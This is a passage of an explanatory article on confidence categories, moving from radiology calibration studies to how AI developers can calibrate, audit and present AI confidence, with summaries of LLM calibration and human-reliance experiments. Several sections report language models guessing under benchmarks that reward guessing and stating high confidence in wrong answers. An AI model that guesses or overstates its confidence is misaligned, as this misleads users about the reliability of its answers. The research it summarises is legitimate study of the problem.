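To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 100% into 100 narrow bins. A report that contains "may represent" counts partly towards many bins, but mostly towards those near 50%, where its curve is highest. For each bin, they compare the average stated probability with the share of patients who had the condition, and then average the gaps:

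calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of reports in the bin) × |share with the condition − average stated probability|

The vertical bars mean that the size of the gap counts, not its direction.

Next, the researchers calculate how much the error would change if radiologists replaced each phrase with each of the others. They use an optimization technique called optimal transport to find the best set of replacements, with a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The resulting map from old phrases to new ones could, for example, change 30% of uses of "likely" to "maybe". Radiologists would find a partial replacement like this hard to follow because the map doesn't specify which reports to change, so the researchers chose settings that make partial replacements rare.

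They tested the method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Each patient had both scans within 12 hours of each other in 2023. The X-ray report served as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. They used half the pairs to build the maps and half to test them.

Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. They also differed in the phrases they used, with one often writing "may" and another "likely". For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the map replaced both "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, "may" replaces "absent" in the paper's text but "present" in a figure caption. Only the version in the text would correct underconfidence. The new phrases improved both calibration error and Brier score on the test reports for edema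 and atelectasis.

Wang and colleagues also report that radiologists were underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with phrases such as "likely". The method may produce some of this pattern. Suppose a radiologist writes "maybe" in every report, the curve for "maybe" is centred on 50%, and exactly half the patients have the condition. The reports count partly towards the 30% bin, where a disease rate of 50% looks like underconfidence, and partly towards the 70% bin, where it looks like overconfidence. With the paper's example curve for "maybe", the calibration error would be about 19 percentage points, but it would be zero if "maybe" were treated as exactly 50%. The differences between conditions are harder to explain this way.

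The CT reports are an imperfect standard because they contain hedges too. The researchers extracted the conditions and phrases from the reports with a language model, which was 97% accurate on X-ray reports and 91% accurate on CT reports when tested on about 150 hand-labelled examples. Patients who need both scans within 12 hours may be sicker or harder to diagnose than most, so the maps might not suit patients who have only an X-ray.

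No radiologist has yet tried to follow the maps in practice. Zewe explains that a doctor may start antibiotics at once for a "likely" pneumonia but order a CT scan for a "possible" one, so new wording could change treatment. Replacing both "present" and "likely" with "may" would also hide a useful difference in the radiologist's confidence from the doctor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between calibration and informativeness. If radiologists changed how they used "may", doctors might gradually read it differently, so the researchers would need to repeat the survey.

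### What an audit of an AI system needs

To check and revise confidence categories the same way, an AI developer has to find out which outputs were right. This is easy for exam questions with an answer key, such as those Wang and colleagues used when they applied their method to language models. It is much harder for advice to the public, because most users never report what happened.

Relying on user complaints would make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose it labels 1,000 answers "very likely correct (80–95%)" and users report 30 errors, which suggests that 97% are correct. If the developer checks a random 200 of those answers and finds 50 errors, the real figure is about 75%, below the stated range. Random checks serve the same purpose as the registry search in the Dutch screening programme.

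A developer may also replace a model before its outcomes are known. Doctors usually follow a "probably benign" finding for two years, so if the developer replaces the model after six months, the complete results will describe a model no longer in use. Software has an advantage over radiologists here, because the developer can run the new model on thousands of stored cases with known outcomes. Those cases must be kept out of the model's training data, or the test will overstate its performance. The developer should also record the model and vocabulary versions with each stored output, since a change in either can shift the rates.

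Someone also has to maintain the definitions. In US mammography, the FDA and the American College of Radiology share that role. The FDA controls the legal wording, and in 2003 it approved a new assessment category and clarified the existing ones (*MQSA Alternative Standard #11*). The College controls the probability ranges and descriptors, and in 2025 it rewrote category 0 to match the FDA's latest amendments. When the American College of Radiology (2025) announced the new edition, committee chair Mary Newell said its updates would help practices with peer review during audits.

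An AI developer that controlled both the model and its confidence categories could respond to a bad audit by redefining "very likely" as 70–95%. The label would then be accurate again, but the answers would be no better, and users who had learned the old range would trust them too much. An outside body in charge of the categories, such as a professional society or a regulator, would have less reason to redefine them this way.

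AI systems still had no common confidence vocabulary of this kind in late 2026, though a regulator or standards body may have fixed terms for some narrower use, such as one type of medical device. The US mammography rules set the wording of the facility's report, but not of the output that an AI program shows the radiologist.

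## How an AI system could produce a confidence category

A developer can use existing methods to build confidence categories in four steps, without waiting for a regulator to define them. The developer obtains a signal of how sure the system is of an answer, uses cases with known answers to convert that signal into a realistic probability, maps the probability to a category, and attaches an action to that category. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining a reliable signal, because language models' own statements of confidence are often unreliable.

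### An invented example

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer employees' questions about its travel rules. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has the model answer each question ten times and counts how many runs give the most common answer. To find out how well that count predicts whether the answer is correct, the developer tests it on 2,000 old questions whose answers the travel department knows.

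| Runs that agree | Questions | Correct answers | Share correct | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 828 | 92% | Use |
| 8 or 9 | 500 | 350 | 70% | Check |
| 5 to 7 | 400 | 180 | 45% | Check |
| 4 or fewer | 200 | 30 | 15% | Do not use |

The cut-points between the categories come from the company's costs. Checking an answer takes an employee 6 minutes, looking up the rule from scratch takes 20, and acting on a wrong answer wastes 80. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the average cost of each action in minutes is:

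- Use: 80(1 − p)
- Check, then look up the rule if the answer is wrong: 6 + 20(1 − p)
- Do not use, and look up the rule: 20

Using the answer has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that it is correct, is above 90%. Checking it has the lowest expected loss when p is between 30% and 90%, and ignoring it does when p is below 30%.

The raw signal would have put some answers in the wrong category. When nine out of ten runs agree, the signal suggests 90% confidence, right at the boundary for "Use", but only 70% of the answers in that row were correct. Using them unchecked would lose 24 minutes on average, twice the time it takes to check them.

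With these categories, a question takes the company 11.3 minutes on average. It would take 24.5 minutes if employees used every answer unchecked, and 12.1 if they checked every answer. Nearly all the saving comes from checking, and sorting the answers into categories saves less than a minute more.

The developer also needs enough test questions. With 900 questions in the top row, the 95% confidence interval for the share correct runs from about 90% to 94%, just above the cut-point. With 100 questions, it would run from about 87% to 97%, and the developer couldn't tell whether employees should use those answers unchecked.

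### Choosing a signal

Besides repeated runs, another possible signal of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own text. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. These probabilities require no extra computation, but many commercial services don't provide them, and they depend on an answer's wording as well as its content. Repeated runs avoid both problems but multiply the computation needed. The developer can also ask the model to state a percentage, or convert the hedges in its answer into one.

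Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared these signals on several sets of factual questions. They scored the hedges with a small program trained on people's ratings of how confident sentences sounded. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, excluding those the model declined to answer.

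| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentage | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 47 | 43 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 34 | 29 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 20 | 49 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 | 19 | 46 | 30 |

No signal was best for every model, and even the smallest error was 19 points. Telling the models to hedge helped three of them a lot but barely helped GPT-5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 80 models, found that hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities or stated percentages, but it did not test repeated runs.

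A good signal gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve measures this, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error matters less when choosing a signal because the next step can correct it.

By that measure, GPT-5's stated percentages (0.72) were much more useful than its hedges (0.53), although their calibration errors were similar. The reverse was true for Claude Sonnet 4, whose hedges scored 0.82 after the instruction and whose percentages scored 0.49. These models date from 2025, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on the model in use.

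### What recalibration can correct

Recalibration replaces the raw signal with the share of correct answers observed at that signal level, as in the travel example. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve to the observed results that never gives a higher signal a lower probability.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* used isotonic regression to recalibrate seven signals from GPT-4o on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical questions. Average calibration errors ranged from 12 to 67 percentage points before recalibration and from 3 to 6 afterward.

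The ability to separate right from wrong answers doesn't improve in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a signal based on the model's hedges had a calibration error of only half a percentage point, but an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.6. A developer could publish accurate probabilities from such a signal, but most answers would get nearly the same probability.

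A conversion table may also fail on a new subject. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured how consistent a model's repeated answers were when it used each hedging phrase, then checked how well the average consistency for that phrase predicted the model's consistency on other questions.

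For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and by 26 on questions from other sets. The errors were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8 and 12 points, but its consistency was easier to predict because nearly all its phrases went with similar levels of it. Liu and Cohan measured consistency, not correctness, but for either measure, a table built from trivia questions may not suit medical ones.

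The order of the phrases seemed more stable than their values. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between the rankings on different question sets was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out answers without a hedge. Much of the apparent stability came from the model being more consistent when it didn't hedge. A developer who has only the model's wording may therefore learn more from whether the model hedged than from which hedge it chose.

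### Reading a probability word and using one

Most large models assign probability words roughly the same values as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports a test in which 19 models each converted 11 words into numbers, ten times per word. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost exactly the expected values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%.

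The models also read most of the other words as somewhat more probable than people do. Their values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, while people's added up to 85. If a model means 25% by "unlikely" when it describes a side effect, a patient may take the risk to be lower. The gap may be about two points larger on average for negative words, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only 19 models.

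The same researchers tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase meant. A model that always answered "50" in the second conversation would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error after converting to words and back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
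| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 points |

Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of phrases, but this accounts for less than two points of GPT-5.5's error. The smallest models did worse than the constant answer. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's values steadier, but not always. When asked to explain, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes assigned 50% to "impossible", and at least once 90%.

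Context can also shift the readings. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, later published in *npj Complexity*) tested 17 words and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some but not others. Differences also appeared when the researchers introduced gendered roles or Chinese contexts. Both models are now old, and results from the larger models in the 2026 comparison suggest that the basic readings have become fairly reliable.

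A model that can define a confidence term correctly may still attach it to the wrong answers, just as radiologists who share a definition can disagree about a case. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measures this in the simplest way, by calculating what share of the answers containing a given phrase are correct.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* uses a related method called VOCAL. It gives each phrase a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values until they best predict which answers were correct. If an answer contains several phrases, VOCAL averages their values. It also pulls the values of similarly worded phrases towards each other, because some phrases are too rare to get a stable value on their own. The table compares GPT-4o's values on science questions with people's readings of the same phrases.

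| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The large gaps are probably exaggerated. The published values for GPT-4o run exactly from 0 to 1 and are all multiples of 1/31, as one would expect if the researchers had rounded the original values to two decimal places and then stretched their range of 0.31 to fill the scale. In that case, the 0 for "likely" means that it had the lowest value of any phrase, not that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word.

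The order is still strange, with "very likely" well below "I think". A user who trusted "very likely" more would have been misled, at least on these questions.

A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software choose the category instead of the model. In the travel example, the model only answers questions. The software counts the matching answers, looks up the row for that count and prints the category, so the same count always produces the same category.

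### When a model rates its own answers

A simpler method would be to give the model a list of categories and ask it to pick one. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VIALS* with 161 questions about images from biology laboratories, such as gel blots and plasmid maps. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The prompt defined 4 as "likely correct; only limited uncertainty remains" and 5 as a clear interpretation with little meaningful uncertainty.

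In the main test, which did not include the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, and both were right only 26.5% of the time. The ratings gave users little warning of wrong answers. For every model, at most 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5 were correct. Lau and colleagues call this severe miscalibration.

The ratings were somewhat informative for seven of the nine models in the comparison. Answers these models rated 4 or 5 were correct more often than their other answers, by about 6 to 20 percentage points. The other two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, which left too few lower-rated answers to compare.

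This scale resembles BI-RADS only superficially, because its levels have names but no probabilities, and nobody had checked them against outcomes before the test. The developer could have made the ratings accurate by recalibrating them, relabelling a 4 or 5 as "30% or less". But nearly every answer would then have been "Do not use" under the travel company's cut-points.

The conversion table would also have gone out of date quickly. When Lau and colleagues let Claude Opus 5 use software to crop, enlarge and measure the images, its accuracy rose from 24.4% to as much as 65.8%. A developer who added such tools would have to work out the meaning of each rating again.

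Printing the ranges in the prompt at least tells the model what each category should mean. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten categories, each covering ten percentage points, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The prompt included the ranges, but the model replied with only the category's name. Equal ranges are questionable because a 91% and a 99% chance of being right can call for different actions, and in the forecasting tournament, narrow ranges near the ends of the scale preserved the most accuracy.

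### Explicit confidence targets

A system could decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a level the user sets, instead of reporting that confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models this way and argues that models guess because ordinary tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined marked each response only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer.

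Under their proposal, each question comes with a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is q, the average score from answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive only when q is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses a full point. (For a target of 75%, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) The rule is equivalent to the action threshold from medical decisions, with a benefit of 1 for a correct answer and a harm of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one.

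Such penalties have often had little effect on models' answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, which correspond to targets of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that declines every question scores 0.

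*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes other experiments, by Wu and colleagues, in which leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew but still departed from the best strategy. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

The weak point seems to be how models act on their confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering even when prompted to use their stated confidence to avoid the penalty. Yet scores improved when the researchers applied a cut-off to the same stated confidence afterwards, according to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. This is a good reason for a developer to have software choose the action based on the stated confidence, as in the travel example.

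Training can change the behaviour, but the model also gives fewer correct answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate small model for each penalty. On competition mathematics, the model trained with no penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong. The second model declined 34% of the problems, and its share of correct answers fell from about 88% to 63%. It lost about three correct answers for each mistake it avoided, which is worthwhile if a mistake is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good.

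Training one model to follow any target proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure to how the training method rescales scores. The method scores several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose three answers are correct and one is wrong. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 1, 1, 1 and −9 with a penalty of 9. After rescaling, both groups become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the larger penalty has the same effect on the model as the smaller one.

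He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards and penalties for high targets, without changing the point at which answering has a higher expected reward than declining. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about 49% of questions, up from about 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

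An average can hide such failures. Across all the test questions combined, a larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short of its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it fell short by 37 points. A user who mainly asked for facts would have found the model far less reliable than the combined figure implied.

In one of the comparisons, He and colleagues tested a model trained to report its confidence as a number. The prompt allowed any number of decimal places, but in the outputs they examined, the model used only steps of 0.1. Sorting those outputs into eleven categories, one for each step from 0 to 1, would therefore lose no information.

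### A category for missing evidence

Under a confidence target, "I don't know" scores 0 whether the question is close or the system lacks something the user could supply.

Sometimes the model lacks information that only the user has. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The question doesn't show which kind the person meant, so asking which one would be more useful than reporting 50% confidence. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

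A range of probabilities can express some of this difference. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* that the usual ways of asking for a probability fail in some settings, including ambiguous questions, and propose prompts based on imprecise probabilities. In that approach, a system with balanced and complete evidence might report 50%, while one that lacks a key document might report 10–90%. The wide range shows the user that the estimate could change a lot, but doesn't identify what is missing.

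Models often guess when they lack an answer. A simple measure of guessing is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues' results imply that this rate was typically above 90% for the models they tested, which got more than 10% of the questions wrong and declined fewer than 1%. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may guess less. A developer should publish the rate next to the share of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate of zero.

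To test whether a system notices missing evidence, a developer can ask questions that its documents can't answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, and calls such questions "knowledge-gap canaries". A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. The researchers didn't tell the systems about the scoring because they wanted to measure the products' default behavior. Including unanswerable questions also makes the missing-evidence category easy to audit, since the developer knows in advance which questions belong in it.

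In the travel example, suppose that 120 of the 200 questions in the bottom row concern a new Lisbon office whose rules nobody has uploaded. If the system labeled its answers "Do not use", 120 employees would have to look up the rules themselves, which would take 40 hours in total. The label "Missing: travel rules for the Lisbon office" would instead prompt the company to upload one document.

Software could assign this category before the model answers, by checking whether the collection contains rules for the relevant office. The developer should also require the system to name the missing item, as radiologists should name the next step when they use category 0. Otherwise the system could put any difficult question in this category, and employees could not tell whether another document would help.

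## How people respond to AI confidence shown as words, numbers or categories

Software can print "Check" beside an answer, but the reader decides whether to check it. Developers therefore need to find out how people respond to confidence reports, even accurate ones. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Experiments on this question measure trust, decision accuracy or both. Trust is what people report in a questionnaire, such as how accurate an answer seems or whether they would use the system again. Decision accuracy is how often their final decision is right. A display that raises trust in both right and wrong answers may make a system more popular, but it won't improve people's decisions.

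### Radiologists with wrong BI-RADS suggestions

The closest test in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

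| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the radiologists never read mammograms without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy, which would account for part of the gap. Some errors, such as choosing category 5 instead of 4, may also not have affected care.

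The study also had no group that saw probabilities, as Humpherys and Jones point out, so nobody knows whether the radiologists would have resisted a wrong "30% chance of cancer" better than a wrong "BI-RADS 4". Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output as one possible remedy, according to RSNA.

### Residents with wrong percentages

Wrong percentages can mislead doctors too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents, doctors in specialist training, read written reports on 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk as a percentage and a statement interpreting it. For each case, a resident saw either a reasonable estimate or a deliberately wrong one, then chose between routine screening, early follow-up, more imaging and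 biopsy.

Residents in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. In malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, although each figure comes from only about 25 decisions. Accuracy hardly changed among residents in their last two years, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They may have resisted wrong estimates better than Dratsch's most experienced readers because the reports already described the findings in words, so the residents didn't have to interpret an image.

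The percentages in this experiment also conflicted with BI-RADS. The researchers classed estimates of 0–32% as low risk and 33–66% as intermediate, and they treated category 3 as intermediate, although BI-RADS defines it as a risk of at most 2%. Readers need to know the threshold to act correctly on a percentage. Under the BI-RADS cut-points, a resident who saw a false estimate of 25% for a malignant case should still have recommended a biopsy. Those who didn't were probably following the interpretation or their own sense that 25% is low.

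The two studies can't settle which format misleads people more. One used images and the other text, and they scored the answers differently.

Wrong AI output can also change where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system missed a cancer. Radiologists looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A better confidence format might not help a radiologist who has already stopped looking. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* suggested hiding the AI output until they have formed their own impression.

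### Hedged answers to medical questions

Hedges in everyday language can improve people's decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot search engine, half of them wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in a general form for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). Everyone could also search the internet.

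| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI system | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct final answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate, which isn't surprising because the system was right only half the time.

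Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

Adding a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the answer was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the answer was correct. At those rates, a first-person hedge helps on average only if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. General hedges raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong answers but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% on correct ones, so they help only if that chance is below about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis. Still, hedging every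 answer from a system that is right 95% of the time would probably make its users' decisions worse.

The hedges that improved decisions also made people less willing to use the system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment with 210 participants, has a similar result. Participants made some of their best decisions with hedged messages but rated those messages among the least smooth. They found generic messages the most fluent and accepted almost everything the system proposed in them.

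In *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), a Chinese experiment with 547 participants, highly uncertain statements about a disputed scientific topic lowered trust but led to longer conversations with the model. A developer who chooses a display by its satisfaction ratings may pick the one that leads to the worst decisions.

### One score, scored steps or highlighted words

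A long answer can be reliable in one part and doubtful in another, so a developer might show uncertainty for each part. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 participants and eight medical questions. GPT-4o-mini had answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw a single percentage and a bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

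| Uncertainty display | Same answer as the AI system | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Percentage for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays raised accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the system more often, apparently even when it was wrong. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for wrong answers: people agreed with 57–58% of them with highlighting and 47–52% without any uncertainty display. Perhaps people assumed that the words that weren't red were safe, although the experiment didn't test this.

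The diagram of reasoning steps discouraged people from checking elsewhere. Participants clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no information about uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. But it didn't make participants' answers more accurate, so they may have assumed the display had been verified because it was detailed.

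The single percentage made people slightly less confident in their own answers and had no detectable effect on agreement or accuracy. This doesn't show that hedges work and percentages don't, because Kim's hedges appeared on half of the answers, whereas these percentages came from the model itself, and models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Also, with only 48 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 15 percentage points or more.

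### "High confidence" compared with "85%"

One much larger experiment did compare labels with percentages for the same answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the incorrect drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

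Some participants saw a high- or low-confidence label below the answer, and some saw "85%" or "30%". Others saw the label in a larger bubble, a list of sources, sources with a worded statement of confidence, or only the answer.

People trusted answers with labels only slightly more than answers with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw a label would give the higher trust rating about 54% of the time. The two formats didn't differ significantly in how accurate people thought the answers were.

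Higher average trust doesn't support using labels, because the average includes trust in wrong answers. The difference in how people respond to high and low confidence matters more, and it was small. Across all the formats that showed confidence, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this gap depended on the format. Even the low-confidence average was above the midpoint of the scale, so people tended to think an answer was accurate even when it was shown with low confidence.

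The participants only rated the answers and made no decisions, so the experiment can't show which format leads to better decisions. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected trust. A wrong answer shown with high confidence damaged trust more than one shown with low confidence.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But the interviewees disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took them as the chance that the answer was right. Others took them as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

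In a survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. Developers can't assume that people will ask for a confidence report, even if they say they want one.

Other experiments confirm that people notice confidence cues, but these experiments don't compare words, numbers and categories. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which tested three levels of worded certainty, people were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. Their confidence also depended on the length of the explanation, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people thought an AI system was more accurate after seeing confidence levels, but their satisfaction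 hardly changed.

Colour has had less testing. Kim and colleagues describe a study of a music recommender that expressed confidence through language and colour. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging people to rely on the system too much. Because the recommender used both cues, the results don't show how people would respond to traffic-light colours alone.

### Advice worded as an instruction

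Each BI-RADS category comes with a recommended action, unlike "high confidence" or "85%". Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how much difference an explicit instruction makes. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might become violent.

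For some participants, an AI system recommended calling the police or getting medical help. For others, the system had the same underlying output but only flagged a risk of violence where it would have recommended the police, and showed no flag where it would have recommended medical help. The table shows how much a recommendation or flag multiplied the odds that a participant called the police. A value of 1 means no effect.

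| AI system and participants | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased system, clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Unbiased system, other people | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Biased system, clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Biased system, other people | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If half of the clinicians would have called the police without a recommendation, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that share to 73%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise it to 61%. Instructions therefore had a much stronger effect than flags that conveyed the same judgement.

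The biased system recommended calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. Participants who received its instructions did the same, although people without AI advice showed no such bias. Participants who received flags instead made unbiased decisions. Clinicians were about as vulnerable to the biased instructions as the other participants.

An instruction makes people more likely to follow the system, whether or not they should. Adam and colleagues measured bias, not how often participants made the right choice, so their experiment doesn't show when an instruction does more good than harm. It does suggest that developers should attach a firm action only to a category with a well-tested error rate.

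### Ease, speed and a next step

Designers often recommend categories because they are easy to understand. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, advises developers to express confidence values in familiar terms and, where possible, give people an action to take. It recommends numbers where people expect statistical information. Clinicians in the *Expert Perspectives* interviews wanted AI output they could interpret quickly on an uncluttered screen. These opinions are reasonable, but they don't show whether such designs improve decisions.

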